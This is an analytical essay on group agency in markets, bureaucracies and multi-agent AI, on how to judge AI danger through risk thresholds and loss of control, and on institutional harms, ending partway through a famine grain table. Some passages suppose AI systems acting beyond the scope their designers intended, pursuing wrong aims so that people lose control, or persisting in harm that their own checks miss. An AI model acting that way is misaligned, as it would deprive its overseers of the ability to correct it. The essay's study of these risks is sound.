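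If ten AI agents investigate a fault and settle each question by majority vote, their combined report may contradict itself, as with the judges. If another agent collected the findings and applied a fixed rule, the set would have a judgement of its own. List notes that research on systems of many AI agents has mostly studied how the members interact, and less often whether the whole is an agent. He thinks we can regard group agents as AI systems that run on social rather than electronic hardware. This is close to Stross's claim that companies are slow AIs, but List's claim is only about agency, not about how clever a company is.

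### What if the consequences changed?

A more direct way to detect an agent is to change the effects of its actions and see whether it acts differently. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

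Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now make the ice so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. Heading right gives

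0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30,

and heading left gives 0.70. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and starts to head left is choosing for the effects. A clockwork mouse that always runs right is not, even though it did equally well before the ice changed.

The same method separates ends from means. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, then it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. In principle, the same test could show whether a company wants a large market share for its own sake or only for the profit.

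An older approach, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, is to treat something as if it had beliefs and goals and see whether this predicts its behaviour. Dennett calls anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way an intentional system. This includes people and complex animals but not a volcano, since physics explains it better. List treats such predictability as good evidence of agency but not as agency itself.

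The clockwork mouse shows the difference between the two approaches. On ordinary ice, the assumption that it wants the cheese predicts its every move, and fails only when somebody changes the ice. A defender of Dennett could reply that voluminous prediction has to cover such changes too, and Kenton and colleagues allow that their definition may be an elaboration of his idea. Dennett's stance is easier to apply to states, because nobody can rerun the Cold War to see how they would have acted if their actions had different consequences.

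Kuipers's textbook definition of an agent was loose enough to include a thermostat. Kenton and colleagues exclude it because, if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But they count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, since designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. For most AI programs that learn by trial and error, they likewise consider the learning process an agent, but generally not the finished program, which no longer learns.

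A market seems to be like the thermostat. If users of tin responded less to its price, a shortage would push the price up further. This doesn't by itself show that the market adapts, because a thermostat also runs a weak heater for longer. A speculative bubble is the counterpart of the rewired heater. Higher prices attract buyers instead of putting them off, so the price keeps rising even though each rise makes the shortage worse. No trader has the job of bringing supply and demand together, so no trader changes course when rising prices stop doing it. An exchange may rewrite its rules after a crash, but then the agent is the market together with the people who run it.

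A tax office passes the test if it moves staff to other work when it finds that its audits no longer raise money, but fails if it goes on demanding a form for years after the form stopped being useful. An organisation must know that the consequences have changed before it can respond, and it is also hard to say when an organisation knows this. Before the *Challenger* launch, Morton Thiokol's engineers warned their managers about the cold, and the managers overruled them. One could say that the company knew and failed to respond, or that only the engineers knew, because they hadn't convinced the people who decided for the company.

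AI agents are the one case where researchers can easily run the experiment, since they can restart the same agents many times and change one thing. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, so it resembles the finished program that no longer learns. But an AI agent reads the results of its actions and can change its plan in response. Researchers could test a whole set of agents by changing the effect of their combined work while keeping each member's task the same. Suppose ten agents each write part of a program, and the assembled program begins to delete customers' files. If every agent carries on because its own part still passes its checks, the set is not an agent in this sense, however capable its members are.

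The whole can also have an aim that no part has. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design for learning programs, called actor-critic, which has two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each possible action would bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. If *R* is the actual reward and *Y* the critic's estimate for the chosen action, the actor tries to make *Y* as high as possible and the critic tries to maximise

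−(*R* − *Y*)²,

which only means making its estimate accurate. Neither part pursues the reward itself, yet the pair does. The authors accept a description of the system as two agents and also a coarser one as a single agent. They warn that an analysis which treats only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

Their method goes wrong when separate agents have the same aim. In their example, a robot wants exactly what the person it helps wants, and the method merges the two into one agent. They call this result incorrect and hope to tell robot and person apart with a condition about what each remembers. Merging looks less like a mistake for a thousand copies of one AI model with a single goal. If someone stops one copy, the rest continue towards the same end, so that person in effect faces one opponent.

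### Do the aims fit together?

Many economic models replace all the consumers in a country with a single "representative" consumer whose choices stand for their combined choices. Kirman (1992) argued in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that this is unjustified and usually misleading, even if every real consumer is perfectly rational.

The mathematical basis for this objection is a theorem that the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s. It concerns excess demand, which is the amount of a good that people want at given prices minus the amount available. Suppose that everybody in a market has stable preferences and always picks what they like best among the things they can afford. Total excess demand then has three properties:

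- It has no sudden jumps as prices change.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.
- Its total value across all goods is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.

Apart from this, market demand can have practically any shape. Demand for a good can rise when its price rises, and several different sets of prices may balance supply and demand. A consistent person's choices follow stricter rules. For example, if she picks tea when she could have afforded coffee, she won't pick coffee on another day when she could have afforded the same tea. The theorem shows that a market need not follow such rules even if everybody in it does.

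A group of consumers may not behave like a single consumer, because prices affect what people earn as well as what they pay. Imagine a town with one landlord, who spends everything on wine, and one worker, who spends everything on bread. Wine and bread both cost $1. The worker earns $60 and the landlord $40, so the town buys 60 loaves and 40 bottles. Then rents rise and wages fall until the worker earns $40 and the landlord $60, and the town buys 40 loaves and 60 bottles. The town seems to have developed a taste for wine, though neither person's tastes have changed. One person who owned both the land and the labour would have had no reason to buy anything different, because the total income is still $100 and the prices of bread and wine are the same.

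The theorem holds even if everyone has identical preferences, provided people start with different possessions and want a different mix of goods as they get richer.

Markets can still be orderly. Kirman began by observing that millions of people with separate interests end up more or less coordinated. Gode and Sunder's random traders achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade without any common purpose. But many different outcomes are efficient, and which one a market reaches depends on who owned what at the start, so its efficiency doesn't reveal a preference among them. The theorem is also about what can happen, not what usually does. In most real markets, people buy less of something when its price rises.

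Inferring aims from group behaviour is also risky. According to *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences*, people who all follow one theory of decision-making can collectively behave as though they followed a competing one.

A committee can have inconsistent preferences even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three officials are choosing between a bridge, a hospital and a school. The first ranks them bridge, hospital, school; the second ranks them hospital, school, bridge; and the third ranks them school, bridge, hospital. Majorities then prefer the bridge to the hospital, the hospital to the school, and the school to the bridge, so whoever decides the order of the votes can choose the winner. A ministry can avoid this by giving the minister the final say, which makes its aims coherent because they are the minister's aims. That makes the ministry more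 effective, but it weakens the claim that the ministry is an agent in addition to the minister.

Firms have a simpler aim, and List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does.

Whether a group of AI agents acts as one agent depends on whom they work for. Ten agents told to raise the same sales figure share an aim from the start. If they act for ten customers and trade with one another, they form a market, and their combined choices may not look like those of one agent, even if all ten run on the same model.

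### Information that only the group has

The remaining test doesn't require anyone to know what the group wants. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses information theory to measure whether a set of AI agents is more than a collection of individuals. He looks for synergy, which is information about an outcome that several parts carry jointly and no single part carries alone. His simplest measure, when one looks a single step ahead, is

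*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

- *V*ₜ is some measure of the whole group at time *t*, such as its total output, and *V*ₜ₊₁ is the same measure one step later.
- *X*ₖ,ₜ is what member *k* is doing at time *t*.
- *I*(*A*; *B*), the mutual information, is how much knowing *A* reduces one's uncertainty about *B*. The unit is the bit, which is what one learns from the result of a fair coin toss.
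- Σₖ means adding up over all the members.

The first term is how well the group's present state predicts its next state. The second is the sum of how well each member alone predicts that next state. If *S* is positive, the whole predicts its own future better than the separate parts can account for.

Suppose that three members each hold a 0 or a 1, which they draw afresh at random at every step. The only restriction is that the number of 1s stays odd if it started odd and even if it started even, and both starts are equally likely. Let *V* be whether the number is odd or even. Anyone who knows *V* now also knows it at the next step, so the first term is 1 bit. Anyone who sees just one member learns nothing about *V*, because the other two could make the number odd or even with equal probability. The second term is therefore zero, and

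*S* = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Now suppose that all three members hold a copy of one lasting bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let *V* be that bit. The group still predicts its own future perfectly, so the first term is again 1. But each member does so too, and the formula counts this three times:

*S* = 1 − (1 + 1 + 1) = −2 bits.

A thousand copies would score −999. Three identical AI agents that always make the same move at the same time therefore fail the test badly, although they may seem like one agent to the people they affect. Copying can also hide real synergy. If the three members hold both the copied bit and the odd-or-even pattern, the group carries 2 bits about its future and each member alone carries 1, so *S* = 2 − 3 = −1. Riedl acknowledges that overlap between members can make the score negative even when synergy exists.

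Riedl tried the measure on a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are. The game is hard for agents that all think alike, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. If the target is 55, ten agents that move together will keep jumping between 50 and 60. To hit the target, they have to guess differently, for example with five saying 5 and five saying 6.

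He ran 600 games with groups of ten agents based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. There were three conditions, with 200 games each:

- In the plain condition, the agents had only the rules.
- In the persona condition, each also had a character with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values.
- In the theory-of-mind condition, they had characters and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

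Riedl's data suggest only a small tendency towards synergy across many games, and they don't show which groups had it. Only about 3.5 per cent of the games had a value of *S* that was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, which is fewer than the 5 per cent or so expected by chance. When Riedl pooled all the games, the combined result was highly significant, and so was a check on the typical value of *S* after he corrected for bias.

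Riedl also measured how well the current guesses of any three agents jointly predicted the group's next error. The guesses predicted almost nothing in the plain and persona conditions, but they clearly predicted the error in the theory-of-mind condition. The third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair already revealed, which suggests that these groups were stable mainly because their members were aligned. *S* penalises this kind of overlap, and the evidence for positive *S* was weakest in this condition. The agents also settled into more distinct roles when they had personas, and most of all when they had the theory-of-mind instruction as well.

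None of this made a significant difference to how often the groups won. Neither synergy nor overlap predicted success on its own, but groups with a lot of both did better. Riedl concludes that an effective group needs a shared goal and members who contribute different things. Three of the four other models he tried gave broadly similar results. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly stayed stuck in the back-and-forth guessing.

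Riedl says he did not set out to show that a team beats a single agent, and in this game it almost certainly wouldn't. One agent that could name the total would find any target between 1 and 1,000 in at most ten guesses by halving the range each time. The task is difficult only because ten agents share it without talking, and in his preliminary games each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent.

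The measure gives a strange result for markets. Traders in the same good can all see the latest price and bid close to it, so each bid alone carries a lot of information about the next price. Added up over thousands of traders, this overlapping information would probably far exceed the information the price carries about its own future, and *S* would be negative. A market could therefore score like a set of identical copies, even though it is Hayek's standard example of knowledge that nobody holds in full.

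A bureaucracy may score higher. Suppose that a permit needs approval from two offices, that each independently approves half of all applications, and that the decision then stands. The decision carries 0.81 bits, and each office's answer alone gives 0.31 bits about it, so *S* is about 0.81 − (2 × 0.31) = 0.19. The score is positive because one office's approval doesn't determine the decision without the other's.

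### What the tests miss

None of the four tests measures ability or danger, and a cricket club with a sensible constitution could pass most of them. List and Pettit's test works best for groups whose verdicts differ from their members' opinions, so it detects little when everyone agrees. If all the members of a militia want the same war, the group's judgement matches each member's, and the case for calling the militia a separate agent has to rest on how it acts.

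A system that never adapts, such as a minefield, fails Kenton and colleagues' test but can still kill people. Their definition also sets no limit on response time, so a state that corrects a bad policy after thirty years and an AI agent that changes its plan in thirty seconds both qualify, even though they would be very different opponents.

Consistency is a poor test of whether something is an agent. Most people choose inconsistently at times, and nobody concludes that they have no aims. Conversely, if everyone in a country divided their spending between goods in the same way, whether rich or poor, the country as a whole would buy exactly what one consistent person would buy, even if its inhabitants had never met.

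A synergy measurement depends on which variable the researcher chooses as *V*. Riedl could use the group's distance from the target because his game had one, but a researcher studying a ministry or a stock exchange is not given a target. The odd-or-even example also has a full bit of synergy, even though it has no goals and takes no actions, and Riedl warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought.

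All four tests also require someone to list the parts first. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, criticize standard definitions of intelligence for assuming that the agent already has goals and a clear boundary, although both may form gradually. They would study how an agent comes into being instead, but they concede that one can never speak clearly about their own concept, and it doesn't yield a usable test. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, since what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the researcher includes. The law and the payroll give a reasonable first answer about who belongs to a company. A set of AI agents may have no such record, and its membership can change within minutes as agents start new copies and shut others down.

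## What does it mean to call an intelligence dangerous now?

Calling an intelligence dangerous now can mean at least four things:

- It has already done serious harm.
- It could do serious harm while its present safeguards are working.
- It could do serious harm if those safeguards failed or somebody switched them off.
- It could not do serious harm itself, but a stronger successor could.

Only the two claims about safeguards are strictly about the present. A record of harm is about the past, though it is usually good evidence about the present. It is weaker evidence if the system has changed, and a system built last month has hardly any record. The claim about a successor is a forecast, and people can make it without contradiction while thinking that every existing system is safe.

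Risk managers usually make a similar distinction between inherent risk, which is the level of risk before any protections, and residual risk, which is the level that remains after them (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Residual risk includes the chance that the protections fail.

The claim that something is dangerous without its safeguards is the most disputed of the four, partly because it is true of nearly every powerful machine. A nuclear reactor without its safety systems could contaminate a whole region, yet most people would call a well-run reactor safe. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), recalls that over many hours the staff at Chernobyl deliberately removed the safety systems and ran an undefended reactor. HSE thought this would be extremely difficult to do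 at a British plant. So people learn little from hearing that a reactor is dangerous without safeguards unless they also know how easily it could lose them.

Nobody knows very well how often protections for AI fail. Engineers in older industries have learned this from long experience, but Ziosi and her colleagues report that many protections for AI are too new to have a track record. Two people can therefore agree about what a model could do without its safeguards and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), xAI accepts that advanced models without any safeguards could make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction.

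People also disagree about what counts as a safeguard. A model's training to refuse harmful requests clearly does. It is less clear whether the police, or the difficulty of buying a dangerous virus, should count. If we judged danger as though none of these existed, almost any chemistry textbook would be dangerous.

### Probability times severity

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

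risk = probability × severity.

Suppose that one system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and that another kills exactly 500 people every year. Their expected tolls are

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year

and

1 × 500 = 500 deaths a year.

The first system is twice as bad by this measure, yet it kills nobody in 999 years out of 1,000. It has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of going a century without a disaster, and by then the second system will have killed 50,000 people. Anyone who judged the two by their records would probably conclude, wrongly, that the second was more dangerous, and might never discover the mistake.

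Years without a disaster are also weak evidence that the first system is safe. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a disaster is impossible and that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. After 50 years without one, she should still think there is about a 49 per cent chance that a disaster is possible.

The same formula connects the two claims about safeguards. If a system's safeguards fail in one year out of 100, and one failure in ten leads to disaster, the yearly chance of disaster is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the same as for the first system above. If the safeguards fail in one year out of ten instead, the chance rises to 0.01, even though the system is no more capable.

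Multiplication treats one accident that kills a thousand people as exactly as bad as a thousand accidents that each kill one. Some regulators disagree. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of the Dutch nuclear industry, where the highest permitted yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × *N* people is

0.00001/*N*².

An accident that kills 10 people is therefore allowed a yearly chance of up to 1 in 100,000, but one that kills 100 is allowed only 1 in 10 million, so ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. Under a rule like this, the system that might kill a million people is far more than twice as bad as the one that kills 500 a year.

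### How much risk is tolerable?

HSE wrote its document because Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The document distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it to get some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

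To find the limits, HSE looked at the risks people already ran. These are the figures from its 1992 revision:

| Yearly chance of death | What HSE used it for | A comparable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should tolerate | Work in the riskier jobs in mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should tolerate from a large industrial plant | Death in a traffic accident |
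| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public's risk from a new nuclear power station | An accident at work in the safest industries |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | Electrocution at home |

Even when a plant's risk is just inside the upper limit, its operator must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. The idea of tolerable risk is still central to the decisions of Britain's current nuclear regulator, ONR.

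These limits protect individuals. For disasters that affect a whole society, HSE compared a few precautions Britain had already taken. Safety improvements at the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, had reduced the yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance that a freak tide would overtop it below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 was perhaps the highest risk of a major disaster that people would tolerate when they had little choice, and that they could reasonably demand a lower risk when they did have a choice. The system that might kill a million people has the same 1 in 1,000 probability, but the disasters in HSE's examples were hundreds of times smaller.

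In United States aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. According to the training firm Sassofia (2024), the European limit means that nobody should expect such a failure in the entire life of all the aircraft of one type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, they fly 60 million hours in total, and a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour has about a 6 per cent chance of happening at least once.

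Aircraft designers don't rely on probabilities alone. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the American guidance behind the limit, tells them to assume that a part has failed and to make sure the aircraft survives. They must also assume further failures on the same flight, unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable. In effect, designers routinely assess how dangerous an aircraft would be without each safeguard in turn.

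The limits are less scientific than they look. Koessler and her colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied figures from other industries or countries, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for events with 1,000 deaths. For events of the same size, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, 100,000 times stricter. Even the nuclear estimates involve judgement. HSE first calculated a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of an uncontrolled release, but then allowed for a chance up to ten times higher because engineers could not quantify some factors.

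### Could AI have a limit like this?

Koessler and her colleagues propose that AI developers and regulators use limits of this kind, in three steps:

1. Decide how likely a harm of a given size may be.
2. Map the routes by which a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards.

That level then becomes a capability threshold, fixed in advance, at which extra precautions apply. This helps because someone has to decide how much harm is too much before the results come in, when a company has less reason to favor a convenient answer. Koessler and her colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make this decision.

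The main difficulty is that the probabilities are poorly known. Few serious incidents have occurred, so estimates depend on risk models and expert opinion. Researchers don't understand well how AI systems fail. Companies know what their AI models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. A company that wants to release a model also has a motive to produce a low estimate.

One suggested remedy is to divide a biological attack into steps, from the idea through acquisition to release, and have a different person estimate the chance of success at each step. This makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but small errors multiply. If each of five steps has a 10 per cent chance of success, the whole attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance. At 30 per cent per step, the chance is about 1 in 400. It would be very hard to tell 10 per cent from 30 for a step that nobody has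 ever attempted with the model's help.

Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. Many estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and her colleagues warn that total risk can then grow without anyone detecting it. If each new model is 10 per cent riskier than the last, each one may look harmless, but after ten models the risk is about 2.6 times what it was.

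For these reasons, Koessler and her colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions for now, but not to settle them. There has been only limited progress since, and nobody can yet place an AI system on a scale like HSE's with any confidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most definitions of intolerable AI risk are still expressed in words or in terms of capability, using phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that are hard to enforce consistently. xAI's framework specifies a level of harm, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but describes the probability only as "non-trivial". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the framework no marks for a fully quantified limit.

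### Capability or power?

Without reliable probabilities, people judge danger by properties they can observe more easily. Capability is the most common, and Koessler and her colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on it until risk estimates improve. They reason that much of the risk comes from abilities that can both help and harm. For example, a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop poisons.

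Capability alone is a poor definition of danger, though. The tin market allocates tin better than any person could, but that doesn't make anyone afraid of it. The harm a capable model does depends on how many people want to misuse it, what other resources they have and how well society has prepared. A test that ignores these things can be too strict, but it can also be too lenient, because some harms, such as violations of basic rights, don't show up in tests of ability. For example, a very simple program could wrongly stop thousands of people's benefits if a government office let it decide their claims.

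The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the word "intelligence" confuses the issue and that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control of advanced AI to stay mainly with people and organisations, and controlling it to become a growing share of people's work (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

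In some cases, power is a much better measure of danger than capability, and it applies to companies, ministries and AI systems. By this measure, several governments are plainly more dangerous today than any AI model that can only answer questions.

Critics doubt that people will keep power over AI as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes their view that people can stay in control without technical breakthroughs. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook, and asks what would then be left for human brains to do. An executive who approves every recommendation still has formal power, but the system is making the decisions. One test of who is in charge is whether the executive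 ever rejects a bad recommendation.

Power is a reasonable guide to how severe a harm could be, but a poor guide to how likely it is. A national health service, for example, has enormous power over people and mostly uses it to help them.

### Can anyone stop it?

A third approach is to ask whether people could stop or correct the system if it went wrong. Loss of control means that they no longer can without unacceptable harm or expense. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition of the term. The definition in a bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any AI that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Read literally, that could cover a shopping assistant that gives legal advice. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for AI safety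 research, reserves the term for cases where people have no clear path to regaining control.

Stix and her colleagues therefore distinguish degrees. They took 12 scenarios from the literature and placed them on two scales: severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gave them three categories:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
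- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction.

The line between the first two categories is based on the level of economic damage at which American security agencies treat an event as national. The paper treats all the boundaries as approximate. Some cases fit none of the categories, because the categories assume that severity and persistence increase together. For example, a computer worm that nobody can eradicate but that only slows some old machines is very persistent but not very severe.

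When we apply the criterion to older systems, we see that stopping a system is different from correcting it. Nobody could stop a modern market economy without unacceptable harm, since cities would soon run out of food. But governments can correct it by, for example, changing taxes or closing an exchange for a day. The same is true of the electricity grid, which few people would call out of control. A society can also lose the ability to stop a system just by coming to depend on it. Stix and her colleagues left this kind of gradual human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.

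Having an off switch isn't enough either. The managers of the *Challenger* launch could have called it off that morning, but their engineers had not convinced them to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the launch to argue that one failure can have several correct descriptions. If launching on that cold morning was the right goal, control failed because a seal could not cope with the temperature. If it was the wrong goal, control failed when the managers chose it.

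Stix and her colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough ability and access that a system with the wrong aims or an ordinary malfunction could trigger a loss of control. This is close to danger without safeguards, because nothing has to have gone wrong yet. They expect society to reach this state unless it manages the pressures towards it well, and they think a loss-of-control threat is then highly likely to follow eventually.

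That conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. A steady yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 adds up to about 63 per cent over a thousand years. But if the chance starts at 1 in 100 and halves every year, the total never reaches 2 per cent. Stix and her colleagues are right that nobody can guarantee the absence of malfunctions, but that doesn't mean the risk stays level. Their advice to give an AI system only the access and permissions its task requires makes sense either way. It limits the system's power and makes it easier to control.

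### What a court would ask

American courts have long had to decide which activities are unusually dangerous, because it affects who pays for accidents. An injured person normally has to show that somebody was careless. Under section 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977), an influential summary of American law, anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous" activity pays for the harm that makes it dangerous, even if they took the utmost care. Section 520, which Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, reproduces, has six factors for courts to consider:

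- There is a high degree of risk of some harm.
- The harm is likely to be great.
- Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.
- The activity is not common.
- The activity is unsuitable for the place where it happens.
- The danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

No single factor decides the matter, and a high risk of great harm is not enough. In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, a case against a power company, Pearson agreed with the other judges on this point and added that he would have reached the same result even if reasonable care could not have removed the risk. In practice, many courts treat whether reasonable care could have removed the risk as decisive, according to *Section 16.35 Reasonable Care Would Have Removed the Danger* (2016).

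It is hard to predict how a court would treat an advanced AI model. The harm could be great, but its probability is unknown. Whether reasonable care would eliminate the risk depends on how well the safeguards work, which is already in dispute. The location factor means little for software that people can use anywhere. Sykes discusses a case in which judges disagreed about what the factors meant and how they applied to the facts, even though the case didn't involve a new technology.

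Under this test, an activity becomes less "abnormally" dangerous as more people take it up, which is odd for a definition of danger. Driving is too common to qualify, however many people die on the roads. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so the same factor would count in their favour. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* sets out a later version, which requires a "foreseeable and highly significant" risk that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care, and still excludes activities in common use. Neither version would cover a whole market, because nobody in particular carries it on and there would be no one to sue.

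The factor about care is the most useful part outside a courtroom. When we apply it, we don't call something dangerous merely because it would be terrible without safeguards, but we also don't assume that the safeguards work.

### Who has to prove it?

When the evidence is thin, the verdict may depend on who has the burden of proof. An aircraft maker must show that a fatal combination of failures is extremely improbable, or change the design. An American court puts the burden on the party claiming danger. One judge rejected the claim that a meat company's plant was abnormally dangerous, because nothing in the record showed that proper care could not have reduced its emissions. An AI model could therefore fail under the aviation rule but pass in court on the same uncertain evidence.

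One can also ask how strong the evidence should be, given what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose that a precaution costs *F*, whether or not the danger is real, and would prevent a harm of size *H*. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the precaution is worth taking when *p* × *H* is greater than *F*, which means when

*p* > *F*/*H*.

If a delay would cost $1 billion and prevent a possible harm of $100 billion, it is worthwhile once the harm is more than 1 per cent likely. If the possible harm is $1,000 billion, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. If closer monitoring would prevent the $100 billion harm for only $10 million, it is worthwhile above 1 in 10,000. A system can therefore be dangerous enough to justify monitoring but not delay, and people who disagree about whether it is "dangerous" may have different precautions in mind.

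False alarms do harm beyond the money spent on them. They may delay a useful medicine, and HSE pointed out that people who avoid one risk are usually choosing another. Stix and her colleagues add that raising the alarm over minor incidents could make people sceptical about loss of control in general, which would make the next warning less effective. But a missed danger may leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Koessler and her colleagues recommend larger margins of safety for harms that are greater and less reversible.

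One weakness of the formula is that if *H* is large enough, almost any *p* will justify almost any precaution, so anyone could justify their demands by mentioning human extinction. But a precaution also has to reduce the risk, and some would not. A ban in one country, for example, might only move the work to another. A made-up *p* also isn't evidence, however large *H* is.

The harm a precaution does also changes over time. Holding back an AI model is usually least harmful before anyone depends on it. Once hospitals and banks rely on it, switching it off does much more damage, so justifying it takes stronger evidence, even though the model is no safer than it was.

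## What harm have markets and bureaucracies done, and what has limited it?

Markets and bureaucracies have done harm on very different scales, from a stock-market crash that lasted about twenty minutes to a famine that killed at least 16.5 million people. The main limit on this harm has been that these institutions can't run without the people in them. It is often hard to tell whether the leaders, the rules or the system as a whole caused the harm, but the distinction matters because replacing a leader doesn't fix a bad rule, and a better rule may not stop competition from pushing every firm the same way.

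### Cigarettes

Tobacco is the standard example of companies harming people for profit. The World Health Organization estimates that it kills more than seven million people a year, over five times the number Stross gave for road deaths worldwide. The business is profitable because nicotine is addictive and the diseases take decades to appear, so most customers are addicted long before they get ill. In December 1953, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to tumours in mice, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and planned a joint campaign to reassure the public. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived people about the dangers of smoking for about fifty years.

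The leaders share the blame, since they knew about the evidence and chose to dispute it. But each company changed its chief executive several times in those fifty years, and the deception continued. This suggests that the job mattered more than the person who held it. Whoever ran a tobacco company had to sell cigarettes, and an executive who admitted the danger when the others did not might have lost customers to them. The law also contributed by keeping cigarettes on sale.

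### A famine in a country with enough food

China's Great Famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found that the countryside as a whole still had enough to eat. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, about 2,329 calories a day remained for each rural person. By their estimate, the average person needed 804 to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth. Mass starvation was therefore possible only if some places had far less food than others.

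They trace the inequality to the way the state collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and didn't change it if the harvest failed. It aimed to take everything beyond what the villagers needed for food and seed, so more fertile regions gave up a larger share. Officials often took more than a year to measure a harvest accurately, so in practice the quotas relied on figures from at least two years before.

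Meng and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented country that has two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tons of grain. The harvest is normal in four years out of five and 20 per cent smaller in the fifth. The state wants everyone to have the same amount on average, so it takes a fixed quantity from each region every year.

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
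| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Taken (−) or given (+) every year | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

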